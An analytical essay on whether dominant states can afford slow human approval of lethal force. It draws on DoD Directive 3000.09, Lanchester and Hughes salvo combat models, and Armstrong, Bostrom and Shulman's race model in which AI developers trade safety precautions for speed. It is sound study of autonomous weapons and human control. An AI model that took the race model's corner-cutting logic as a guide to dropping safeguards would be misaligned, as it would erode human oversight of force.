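# Which states can afford slow human approval of force: relative power, military slack and restraint

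## What does it mean for a state to afford slow approval of force?

Force authorization is the decision, by whoever holds the authority, to allow a particular use of force, such as a platoon opening fire or a missile launch. In modern armed forces, several people often have to agree in turn, and this sequence of people is called an approval chain. Each person may catch a mistake but also takes time, which an enemy can use to move, hide or shoot first.

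Strong states may be able to spare the time that human approval takes when weak ones cannot. An army that far outguns its enemy can let some targets get away, while an army defending its own capital may have to take every shot it gets. This matters more now that software can find targets and some weapons can attack without human approval, because a state that requires approval may face a rival that does not. Whether strength makes this difference depends a good deal on what "strong" and "afford" mean, and on what the people who give approval do.

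### One strike, from detection to impact

Suppose a surveillance drone films a truck that may be carrying a rocket launcher. US military doctrine divides the response into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Analysts notice the truck, work out what and where it is, and keep a camera on it. Most of the approval happens in the "target" step. Staff officers choose a weapon and an aim point and estimate how many civilians the blast would kill. A military lawyer advises whether the strike respects the laws of war, chiefly distinction (attacking only military targets) and proportionality (not causing civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain). A commander with authority for that kind of strike then decides. The crew fires, and someone studies the wreckage to see what the weapon hit.

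Almost anyone along this line can say no, though not with equal force. An analyst who cannot identify the truck stops the process by saying so. In the US system the lawyer advises and the commander decides, so the lawyer's objection is a serious warning but not strictly a veto. A higher headquarters gets involved when the estimate of civilian deaths exceeds the limit the local commander may accept, or when the truck has parked beside a hospital. Political leaders mostly refuse in advance, through rules of engagement (standing orders on when and against whom troops may fire) and lists of places that nobody may hit without special permission. They keep the individual decision to themselves for a few very sensitive targets. Even after approval, the crew can abort if a bus drives into view.

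The military disadvantage of slow approval depends on the target. A bridge will still be there next week, so the staff can finish every check days before the strike with almost no disadvantage. A truck may leave in a few minutes. The disadvantage also depends on latency, the delay between detecting a target and having permission to strike it, and throughput, the number of strike decisions an approval chain can handle in a given time. Long latency lets a single truck escape, while low throughput becomes a problem when five hundred trucks cross the border at once.

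A strike can require several people but only one person's approval. According to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike with one first-person-view drone (a small drone that its pilot steers through its camera) takes three to six people. They include a pilot, someone watching sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander. In this description, only the commander decides whether to engage.

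Spreading the authority to use force is also different from spreading the power to veto it, although people confuse the two. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) sorts command systems by who holds the "decision rights", from a few people at the top to many lower down. Most Western armies profess mission command, in which a leader sets the aim and the acceptable risk and trusts subordinates to decide locally. If five lieutenants have this authority, any one of them can decide to start shooting. A distributed veto lets several people or bodies each stop a use of force, so no one person commands it alone, and five veto-holders would all have to agree before shooting started.

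### In the loop, on the loop, and Directive 3000.09

A human is in the loop when a weapon does not strike until a person approves that strike, and on the loop when the weapon strikes by itself unless a supervising person stops it. If that person is asleep, overloaded or cut off by jamming, a weapon with a human in the loop does nothing, while one with a human on the loop attacks. Slow human decisions therefore lead to missed strikes in the first case and wrong strikes in the second. A state that moves its people from in the loop to on the loop mostly shifts the harm of slow decisions from its own forces to the people it wrongly strikes.

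The best-known official text on the matter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not define "in the loop" or "on the loop" in its glossary, and its own terms match them only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to "in the loop". But the operator may select a "specific target group", such as one formation of tanks, and leave the weapon to time its fire and home in, so a single human choice can cover a dozen vehicles. A general class, such as any tank of a certain model, does not count as a specific group. An autonomous weapon can, once activated, "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised autonomous weapon also lets people break off the attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is "on the loop".

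These definitions do not ban weapons that pick their own targets, but they require every system to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Public statements often go further. A Defense Department official told NOTUS for its June 2026 article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" with autonomous capabilities, though the text does not require this. Human Rights Watch (2023) had already criticised the department for keeping the phrase about human judgment from the 2012 version without clarifying it, and the Senate's draft defence bill for this year, as NOTUS reports, also repeats it without defining it. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on these weapons has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human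 judgement and control", which seems no more precise.

The 2023 version of the directive is the latest known, but it may no longer be in force. The Pentagon issued the original in November 2012 and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, most recently updated it in January 2023. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue another update, to be followed by yearly reviews. The update was still pending when Just Security, an online law and policy journal, discussed it in late July. The deadline fell in early September, and no new text seems to have become public by early October.

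The directive does contain a distributed veto, but it applies to weapons rather than strikes. Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. These reviews happen in peacetime, so they cause no delay on the battlefield. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they defend bases, ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" by striking materiel, such as incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense may also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". So even the department with the largest budget in the world plans for situations in which it does not expect to have time for approval.

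CSIS argues that the official definition still focuses on the drone or missile, even though the software that merges sensor feeds and assigns targets increasingly chooses what to strike. If that is right, a person may approve every strike and still decide very little, because a program has already chosen what appears on the screen. CSIS wants the directive to treat such software as a weapon system in its own right.

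### Why anyone wants several vetoes

People who want several humans in the approval chain are usually worried about one of three harms, and each harm calls for a different kind of veto-holder.

The first is plain error. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Ranger platoon in the Afghan mountains in August 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He approved the fire, his men shot at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos uses the story to argue that humans should keep the lethal decision in close ground combat, because judging a confused scene takes more than matching patterns. The story also shows that a second approver may add little, since anyone listening to the same radio would probably have agreed with him.

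Suppose, for illustration, that a strike needs approval from three people, each of whom mistakenly approves one bad strike in ten. If their mistakes are independent, a bad strike gets all three approvals one time in a thousand. If all three watch the same video and make the same mistakes, the figure stays near one in ten, and the two extra approvers only add delay. Vetoes also stop good strikes. If each approver wrongly blocks one good strike in ten, again independently, only about 73 percent of good strikes are approved. Preventing errors therefore depends much more on whether the approvers have separate information than on how many there are.

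Autonomous weapons could also cause escalation. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, Klare (2019) imagines a pack of robot submarine-hunters trailing a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. Its captain, fearing a first strike, might launch the missiles before losing them. A pilot or drone operator with excellent video could not prevent this, because the danger depends on how the other government interprets the chase. A veto would help only if it were held by someone who knows what that government fears, and that person is usually far from the front and slow to reach. Klare also warns that if a machine chooses to kill unlawfully, courts may struggle to find anyone to hold responsible.

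The remaining purpose is political, to stop one leader from commanding force alone. Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders, and soldiers sometimes refuse. Weapons that need few people weaken that check, and a distributed veto would restore some of it. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, made a related point when he told NOTUS that taking humans out of the decision makes it easier to kill and so easier to go to war. A veto works only if its holders can refuse without being dismissed. The officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 all serve under the same president, so their review may protect quite well against defective weapons but rather poorly against a president who wants a weapon approved. A legislature or a court is harder to dismiss but takes longer to decide.

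### Slack

Slack, the term for being able to bear such a loss, comes from the study of companies. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March used "organizational slack" for the gap between a firm's resources and the payments it must make to keep its members (workers, managers, shareholders) from leaving. Slack builds up in good years as comfortable budgets and easy targets, and the firm draws on it to survive bad ones. Writing in 1981 on how to measure slack, L. J. Bourgeois described it as a cushion of actual or potential resources that lets an organization adjust to pressure from inside or outside.

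Military slack, by analogy, is the loss of efficiency a state can accept and still reach its military aims with losses and spending it will tolerate. Suppose an army's effectiveness with no approval chain is 100. If it could still reach its aims at 60, it has slack of 40. It could therefore accept an approval chain that lowers its effectiveness by 15, but an army that needs 95 could not. Combat arithmetic is needed to estimate how large an advantage produces a given amount of slack. A state may be unable to accept slow approval because it has little slack, or because approval would remove nearly all its effectiveness at a particular task. Missile defence is an example of the second case, because superiority elsewhere does not give the operator more seconds before the missile arrives.

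The analogy between firms and armies is imperfect. Bourgeois proposed measuring a firm's slack from its accounts, but an army's slack depends on its opponent and can be observed only in war, if at all. It varies with relative power, meaning a state's military means compared with those of a given opponent, and even more with the local power ratio, the balance of forces that can reach a particular theatre in time. With the same worldwide budget, the United States has a great deal of slack against a militia without aircraft and perhaps very little against China close to the Chinese coast. A state also has more slack when it aims to hold a border than when it aims to conquer a country.

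A state with military slack can use it for slow approval chains, but it can equally use it to keep a smaller army, win faster, suffer fewer casualties or fight a second war. Slack is therefore no evidence of restraint. Scholars of international politics use terms like hegemonic restraint when a dominant state does choose to limit how it uses its power, by rule, institution or habit. Restraint is slightly better evidence of slack, since a state that keeps strict approval rules through a long war must have been able to bear them in some sense.

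### Three things "afford" can mean

Saying that a state can afford slow approval of force could mean that it still wins, that it wins with losses of life and money it will tolerate, or, most loosely, that it can lose and survive the defeat.

In a real war, a state may be able to afford slow approval in one sense but not in another. The United States left Afghanistan in 2021 with the Taliban back in power, but American territory and government were untouched. Whatever its approval rules contributed to that result, if anything, the United States could afford them in the sense that it survived the defeat. To show that it could afford them in the sense of winning, one would have to argue separately about whether looser rules would have changed the outcome. The middle meaning, that a state can win with losses it is willing to accept, depends on who suffers the losses and whose losses count. Delay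 can leave a patrol under fire while commanders deliberate over an air strike, and a government may decide that it can win under the rules but still be unwilling to accept the extra deaths.

A state's survival does not always depend on being stronger than its opponent. A country with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack, may lose a border war to a much larger neighbour and still expect the neighbour to stop well short of its capital. A small country without such weapons or protectors may not survive one lost campaign, and if slow approval would lose that campaign, the country cannot afford it in any sense. Writers in this field often prove a claim using the loosest meaning of "afford" and then treat it as proved for the strictest.

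### Three claims that can fail separately

The common-sense idea consists of three claims. The first is that dominance gives a state slack. The second is that weaker states lack slack, and so do near-peers, which are rivals strong enough to win at least some battles in the theatre that matters. The third is that the states with the most slack are also best placed to concentrate power at home.

Even if dominance creates slack, weaker states might have it too, because mountains, sea, rich allies, nuclear weapons or modest aims could give them room to be slow. Or weak states might be as pressed as everyone supposes, while dominant states have no slack either because their ambitions grow with their means. Klare quotes a 2018 warning by the Congressional Research Service that enemy systems could make any "man in the loop" role "impractical" and push the US military towards full autonomy. If that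 happened against an opponent far weaker than the United States, it would count against the claim about dominance. If it happened only against China, it would fit that claim and support the one about near-peers.

The domestic claim is the least connected to the others. It could hold even if slack came from wide oceans rather than dominance, since a government with no enemy nearby has more attention and force to spare for its own citizens. It could also be false even if both claims about slack abroad were true. A dictator in a small, poor and threatened country may control his army more tightly than any president of a large one, and a dominant state may have courts, provinces and parties that its military strength does not weaken.

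## How large an advantage absorbs the cost of approval?

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international politics, made the classic case that strength gives states time. In chapter 9 of *Theory of International Politics* (1979), he argues that more powerful states "enjoy wider margins of safety" in dealing with less powerful ones. A mistimed move or a bad policy may be fatal to a weak state, while strong states can be inattentive and "do the same dumb things over again". More sensibly, Waltz adds, they can react slowly, wait to see whether an apparent threat is real, and hold back until the situation is clearer without fearing that the moment to act will pass.

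Waltz was writing about governments, which can often take weeks to decide on a response. He did not specify how large an advantage must be, or claim that the strong always get what they want. In combat, the wait lasts minutes or hours, and the enemy shoots in the meantime. How long a delay a given advantage can offset depends partly on whether the approval chain is short of people or time.

### Buying people and buying minutes

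Suppose an army wants to strike 1,000 targets a day, and three people must each spend ten minutes approving every target. That takes 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts, whom a large army could easily spare. The rate is realistic, since CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports a later pace of 300 to 500 a day.

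Targets do not arrive evenly, though. With three shifts, 21 of the 63 approvers are on duty at any hour, and they clear about 42 targets an hour. If 500 trucks cross the border in one morning, the last one waits almost 12 hours for approval. An army that wants to clear all 500 within an hour needs about 250 approvers on duty, most of whom would have little to do on an ordinary day. A rich state can pay for that idle capacity much more easily than a poor one.

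Money helps less when one particular person has to agree. A commander who spends ten minutes on each target can review 144 a day working around the clock. To review 1,000 a day, the army has to give the same authority to about 21 commanders working eight-hour shifts, and none of them sees the whole campaign. That may be fine if approval is meant to catch errors. If it is meant to secure the agreement of a president, a court or a legislature, the state cannot hire more of them, so it has to ask them to approve fewer and larger decisions, such as whole campaigns or classes of target.

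Delay is harder to reduce by hiring. Three ten-minute approvals take 30 minutes in sequence and 10 in parallel, but extra staff cannot shorten the 10 minutes, because ten lawyers take as long to watch a video as one does. Working in parallel also uses more labour. If each approver rejects half of the targets he sees, sequential approval takes an average of 17.5 minutes of work per target, because later approvers never see the rejected ones, while parallel approval always takes 30. But parallel approvers cannot simply defer to a colleague who has already agreed, so their mistakes may be more independent.

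A state can also approve targets before it needs them. The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines* (2026) describes how Israel's chief of staff came to keep a bound list of Hamas targets, from which he could choose one within minutes of a rocket launch from Gaza. But the information behind an advance approval goes out of date. An analyst told the magazine that when strikes in Gaza killed civilians, it was often because Hamas had left the building and families had moved in.

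Software has reduced both the staff and the time needed, though it is unclear by how much. The best-known figures come from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System. Maven merges data from satellites and other sensors, highlights possible targets and carries each strike request up the chain of command. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff. The evidence is interviews and an exercise that Probasco's team watched in June 2023, so the comparison is between an exercise and a war, and the Army does not seem to have published the measurements behind it. The Economist reports a smaller reduction. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel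 who led Maven's development at the corps, told it that a classified study had found that staff could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower. Both figures are now out of date, as Maven has improved dramatically since Probasco's assessment, according to CSIS.

The drop in latency looks even larger. According to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, Brigadier General John Cogbill, then the corps's deputy commander, told a conference in August 2024 that passing one target digitally to a Marine missile unit had taken 743 minutes in the first exercise, in late 2020. The target was an inflatable tank in the open. By 2024 the corps could pass a target in under a minute. MeriTalk (2024) reported that Cogbill also said a human always stays in the loop to override the AI "if the AI starts to stray".

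Most of the time saved had probably been spent handling data. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the Maven programme, has said that staff used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Software can do much of the gathering without replacing human judgment, but then human approval makes up most of the remaining delay. Thirty minutes of approval adds 4 percent to a 743-minute process, but makes a one-minute process take 31 minutes.

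Commanders will then want to shorten the approval. Probasco reports that Army leaders hope for 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If each decision needs three ten-minute approvals, 500 people must be on duty at once. With 20 people, each target would get 72 seconds of human attention in total.

### When approval slows every shot

Working out how slow fire affects an army requires a model of two forces shooting at each other. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester published the usual one in 1914. Others, including the US naval officer J. V. Chase, independently reached much the same equations.

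Suppose A soldiers face B soldiers, everyone can see and aim at everyone on the other side, and each soldier puts a fixed number of enemies out of action per hour, a for the first army and b for the second. Then:

A's losses per hour = b × B

B's losses per hour = a × A

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that a × A² − b × B² stays constant throughout the battle, a result known as Lanchester's square law. If this quantity is positive at the start, the first army still has soldiers when the second has none. Army size is squared because an army with twice as many soldiers fires twice as many shots and also spreads the enemy's fire over twice as many people.

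Now assume that the two armies are equally good, and that approval divides the first army's rate of effective fire by k. If k is 2, its soldiers hit half as many enemies per hour as they would without approval. The first army wins as long as

k < (A / B)²

and it finishes with √(A² − k × B²) soldiers. An army of 300 facing 100 can therefore slow its fire by any factor below 9, while an army of 120 facing 100 has a limit of 1.44.

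| Factor by which approval slows fire (k) | Losses of 300 against 100 | Losses of 120 against 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no approval) | 17 | 54 |
| 1.4 | 24 | 100 |
| 2 | 35 | defeat |
| 4 | 76 | defeat |
| 8 | 200 | defeat |
| 9 | mutual destruction | defeat |

When 300 soldiers fight 100, the larger army loses 18 more soldiers if it fires at half speed, which a government might well accept to avoid killing the wrong people. At an eighth of full speed it still wins, but loses two soldiers in three. Slow approval can therefore lead to losses a country won't tolerate long before it leads to defeat. It also lengthens the battle. If the smaller army starts by putting five opponents out of action per hour, the larger one needs about 7 hours to win with no approval, 32 hours when k is 4 and 100 hours when k is 8.

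A state with 300 units worldwide but only 120 in the theatre has a limit of 1.44. Americans worry about roughly this situation in the western Pacific.

### From k to minutes

A commander knows how many minutes approval takes but not k, which also depends on how long the targeting cycle takes without approval. If a crew handles one target at a time and needs two hours for each, from search to impact, a 30-minute approval stretches the cycle to 150 minutes. That makes k 1.25, and even the army of 120 still wins. Suppose new software then cuts the two hours to ten minutes on both sides, the enemy uses no approval, and the army sizes and approval rule stay the same. The 30-minute approval now stretches the cycle to 40 minutes, so k is 4. The army of 300 still wins, with heavier losses, but the army of 120 loses.

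Waiting for approval hurts crews less if they keep several requests in the queue and the targets stay where they are. They fire at targets cleared half an hour earlier while newer requests wait, so approval delays their first shot by 30 minutes but hardly slows them afterwards.

Mobile targets make latency much more expensive. Suppose an enemy launcher stays in one place for 20 minutes on average and is as likely to leave in any one minute as in any other. If approval takes t minutes, the share of launchers still there at the end is e^(−t/20), so k is e^(t/20). Putting this into the square law gives the longest delay that a side can accept and still win:

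t = 2 × 20 minutes × ln(A / B)

An army with a 3 to 1 advantage can tolerate a delay of about 44 minutes, so the army of 300 can use three approvals in sequence. At 1.2 to 1 the limit is about 7 minutes, so the army of 120 loses even if its three approvers work in parallel. The tolerable delay grows only with the logarithm of the advantage, so an army would need an advantage of 9 to 1 to tolerate 88 minutes. Shortening the approval, or making enemy launchers easier to follow after they move, is almost certainly cheaper than tripling the advantage.

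### Where numbers count only once

The square law assumes aimed fire at visible enemies. Lanchester contrasted it with ancient battle, in which a man with a sword fights the one man in front of him and the rest of the larger army waits behind. Extra soldiers then replace the fallen without adding to the killing. Artillery that fires blindly into an area follows the same rule for a different reason: a shell hits more people when more people are in the area, so a larger army also offers a better target. In both cases the constant quantity is a × A − b × B, and the larger army wins only if

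k < A / B

Under the linear law, an army of 300 fighting an army of 100 wins only if approval cuts its fire by a factor of less than 3, compared with 9 under the square law. It loses 100 soldiers without approval and 200 when approval halves its fire. For an army of 120 against the same opponent, the limit is a factor of 1.2.

A dominant state may well fight under the law by which numbers help less. Guerrillas in a city can see its soldiers and aim at them, while its soldiers often fire at a street or a tree line. Hidden enemies therefore reduce the benefit of numbers, and wars against them are also the ones where civilians are nearby and approval matters most.

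### When the whole force has to wait

Waiting for approval may also delay a whole force once, as when troops under fire are forbidden to shoot back until the capital changes their orders. Suppose 100 enemies put five opponents out of action per hour and take no losses while the other side waits. An army of 300 shrinks to 100 after 40 hours, so to win it must start firing before then. An army of 120 has less than 4 hours, and an army of 100 cannot wait at all.

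These limits are again the longest an army can wait and still win, even narrowly. If the 300 wait 39 hours, 105 of them are left, and they finish the battle with 32. If they wait 10 hours, 250 are left and 229 survive the battle, about 54 fewer than with no wait. A government could plausibly accept those losses to find out whether the attack was a mistake. In combat, this is the closest case to Waltz's strong state, which holds back until the situation is clearer. The army with a 20 percent advantage can wait only a tenth as long and still win.

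### Missiles arrive in salvos

In Lanchester's model, armies wear each other down gradually, so the losses from a late start build up gradually too. Armstrong (2005) points out in *A stochastic salvo model for naval surface combat* that modern warships rely less on guns and more on guided missiles, such as the Exocets that Argentina fired at British ships in 1982, and that these missiles come in separate salvos. A ship that has to wait for permission to fire may therefore be sunk before permission comes.

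The standard model of such fights is the work of Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives the damage that fleet A does to fleet B with one salvo as

ships of B out of action = (α × A − b₃ × B) / b₁

where A and B are numbers of ships, α is the number of accurate missiles each A ship fires, b₃ the number of incoming missiles each B ship stops, and b₁ the number of hits that put one B ship out of action. The same equation with the letters exchanged gives A's losses. Hughes counts ships out of action and not ships sunk, since sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance and a ship that cannot fight is no threat in the meantime. Lieutenant Jeffrey Cares, his student, put the idea in words that the U.S. Naval Institute (1991) printed as laws of salvo warfare: combat power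 comes in pulses, and the damage is the attacker's pulse minus the defender's actions, relative to the defender's staying power.

Suppose every ship on both sides fires three accurate missiles, stops one incoming missile and is out of action after one hit. If four ships fire first, they launch 12 missiles.

- Against six ships, which stop six missiles, the other six hit, and the whole fleet is out of action before it has fired.
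- Against eight ships, four missiles get through. The four surviving ships fire 12 missiles back, the attackers stop four, and the remaining eight are more than enough to put all four attackers out of action.
- Against twelve ships, every missile is stopped, and the reply is 36 missiles.

An advantage of 3 to 2 gives no slack. The six ships win without losses if they fire first, but both fleets are destroyed if they fire together. With 2 to 1, the larger fleet can let the enemy fire first and still win, but it loses half its ships. With 3 to 1, it can let the enemy fire first and lose none. Under Lanchester's laws the losses from delay rise smoothly, while here they jump from none of the fleet to all of it over a small range of fleet sizes.

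The safe ratio also depends on the weapons. If every ship fires six accurate missiles instead of three and stops only one, four ships firing first send 24 and destroy the fleet of twelve. A fleet now needs an advantage of 6 to 1 to wait without losses. Hughes calls such conditions unstable, meaning that the side with more combat potential can no longer count on winning, and he finds that the risk grows as striking power grows relative to survivability. So a navy can lose its slack without losing a ship if missiles on both sides become more numerous or more accurate. He also finds that the number of ships is consistently the most valuable attribute. A fleet half the size of its opponent needs ships with twice the striking power, twice the defensive fire and twice the staying power to match it.

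These are averages, and Armstrong warns that the average number of surviving ships can be "highly misleading" about what is likely to happen. Suppose each of the twelve ships stops its missile nine times in ten instead of always. The expected number of hits is then about one, and the chance of at least one is 72 percent. Waiting, which lost no ships when every missile was stopped, would now probably lose a warship and its crew.

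### What the equations leave out

Hughes himself says that a combat model has little or no power to predict a battle, because nobody knows the inputs in advance. He cites a thesis by T. R. Beall, who found that simple equations reproduced historical naval battles well if he supplied the facts of each battle, including when each ship opened fire and how often it hit. No model, however detailed, did so without that information. The basic salvo equation also leaves out weapon range and scouting, which may matter more than anything it includes.

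Models of ground combat have done worse, and Hughes says attempts to validate them have gone poorly. In a 1954 paper, J. H. Engel, an American operations analyst, fitted the square law closely to the battle of Iwo Jima, but he estimated the killing rates from the same battle, so the fit is weaker evidence for the law than it seems.

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, gives the most important reason in *Military Power* (2004). He argues that since about 1917 land battles have been decided mainly by how armies employ their forces. Troops can survive much greater firepower if they use cover, spread out, move in small groups under covering fire and hold reserves in depth. Otherwise it destroys them. In his comparisons of past wars, the usual measures of material strength predicted the winner little better than a coin toss. In one of his cases, Operation Goodwood in July 1944, the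 British attacked near Caen with command of the air and far more tanks than the Germans, but lost hundreds of tanks and failed to break through.

Biddle's argument affects the arithmetic of approval in two ways. First, the limits of 9 and 1.44 depend on the assumption that the two armies' soldiers are of equal quality, which is usually false. If the smaller army's soldiers are twice as effective as the larger army's, the limit for the army of 300 falls to 4.5, and the army of 120 loses even without an approval rule. Second, it affects k. Small groups that move under cover have to decide for themselves when to fire, so making a platoon ask permission would do more harm than the minutes of delay suggest, because it would break up the cooperation on which the platoon's survival depends. The same rule might do hardly any harm to a planned air strike.

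The equations also leave out civilians, friendly troops and mistakes. They count every hit as an enemy out of action, so approval appears only as a disadvantage. In practice, approval can save weapons as well as lives. If a battery has 40 missiles and half of the targets it detects are decoys, firing at everything hits about 20 real targets. If an approver recognises four in five decoys, five in six shots go at real targets, and the same 40 missiles hit about 33. When missiles are scarcer than time, an army may fight better with approval.

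### Where seconds decide

In the models, a large enough advantage can absorb almost any delay. This does not hold for defence against incoming missiles, because a larger navy has more guns but each gun has no more time to fire. Because of the curvature of the earth, a radar 20 metres above the waterline first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about a minute and a half. A supersonic missile at 800 metres per second takes about 35 seconds. A gun that can hit the missile only in the last two kilometres has seven seconds to do so in the first case and two and a half in the second.

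Even the strongest states therefore let machines decide when to fire in some situations. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected US warships since 1980, finds, tracks and fires at incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. The Economist reports that humans in the American and Israeli armed forces approve each target except in extreme circumstances, such as air defence against many incoming projectiles. The exemption for defensive weapons in Directive 3000.09 covers the same situation. People still make a decision, but they make it hours earlier, when they judge that the danger justifies switching the system on, and it covers a period of time rather than a single missile.

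The decision whether to fire can go wrong in either direction. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Iraq was not an enemy of the United States, the crew was still radioing the pilot to identify himself, and the ship's Phalanx defensive gun was on standby. The United States was so much stronger than Iraq that the loss did little strategic harm, but that strength did not protect the ship while its crew waited. Fourteen months later, in the same waters, the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter, and its captain approved the launch that killed 290 people. He had only a few minutes to decide, and his crew had misread the aircraft's course, so human approval did not by itself prevent the error.

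In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries, which defend against ballistic missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operation had been largely automatic and that crews had been trained to trust its software. In 2006 the Army's artillery magazine, Field Artillery, carried an article by the psychologist John Hawley on the human lessons. Iraq had hardly any air force left, so almost every aircraft in the sky belonged to the coalition. This dominance meant that crews could check aircraft slowly and carefully, and that automatic errors were likely to hit friendly aircraft. The batteries stayed automatic because the same system had to stop ballistic missiles, which gave crews very little time to respond.

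A dominant navy can use its slack before a missile is launched by buying more interceptors, building ships that survive a hit, or staying further away. Hughes notes that a ship is "unassailable" if its missiles outrange the enemy's, it can reliably find and track every approaching opponent, and it can do its job from a distance. It cannot stay at a distance when it has to escort tankers through a strait or land troops on a beach.

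## Do models of arms competition predict that the stronger side will be more careful?

Combat arithmetic gives the longest delay a state could accept and still win, but a government with plenty of military slack may not want to use it for careful approval. Researchers study what governments would choose with models of races, in which rivals each decide how much speed to give up for safety.

No well-known model of this kind includes an approval chain. Two of the three main ones cover safety precautions in general, and the third represents human control as extra staff. A distributed veto resembles the precautions in these models because it makes accidents less likely and slows a state down. Where it differs from them, the predictions can change a lot.

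### A lead as a safety budget

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. They wrote that the model also fits other races in which finishing first brings a large advantage. (Stuart Armstrong is not the Armstrong of the salvo model.)

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its technology then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, whoever causes it, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

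The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the laggard must cut its precautions to just under s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, so winning is worth about s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). Overtaking therefore pays only if s is greater than Δ / e, and the leader can safely choose

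s = Δ / e

or complete safety if the result is above 1.

With enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader sets its precautions at 0.6, which leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If it set them at 0.8, the laggard could win with precautions just under 0.5, and would prefer that to the payoff of 0.4 it gets from letting the leader win. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can be completely safe. A larger lead allows the leader to take more precautions, but greater enmity reduces the precautions that a given lead allows. If enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the leader with a lead of 0.3 halves its precautions, although neither side has become stronger.

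In this model the leader always wins, however small its lead, because it gives up as much safety as winning requires. Under Lanchester's square law, an army with a 20 percent advantage would lose if it insisted on slow approval. A government that cared more about winning would probably drop the approval rule before losing, so a strong rival might affect its rules of engagement long before causing it to lose battles.

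The formula also assumes that the laggard fears the disaster. If the victims are people it cares nothing about, it will drop every precaution whenever that would let it win. The most safety a careful leader can then choose is s = Δ, or 0.3 instead of 0.6 in the example. Mistaken strikes on civilians often harm people the laggard doesn't care about, while accidental nuclear escalation threatens both sides. So in the model, a leader has more room for a veto against escalation than for one that protects foreign civilians.

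Armstrong and his co-authors also varied how much teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. They drew each capability at random, with every value from 0 to a maximum, μ, equally likely. If no team knows any capability, even its own, all teams choose the same level of precautions, μ / (e × n), where n is the number of teams. A team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses x / (e × n − e + 1), so stronger teams are more careful even when they do not know how far ahead they are. The chances of disaster below follow from their formulas when μ is 2.

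| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra rivals raise the danger here mostly because the runner-up is then likely to be closer to the leader. With everyone's capability known and μ at 2, the most capable of two teams leads by 0.67 on average, and the most capable of five leads the runner-up by only 0.33. This doesn't endanger a state much stronger than each of its rivals, but a state that is merely first in a crowded field has little room for caution.

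Newer work on companies gives some support to the budget idea. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a working paper on AI developers by Dziuda and co-authors. They find that extra resources may improve safety, especially when there are few competitors, because developers can then spend on safety as well as capability.

### The capable laggard who cuts corners

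In the Armstrong model, only the winner's precautions matter, because only the winner's technology gets used. In a military rivalry, the weaker side's precautions matter too, since it has its own missiles and drones and can decide to let them fire without human approval.

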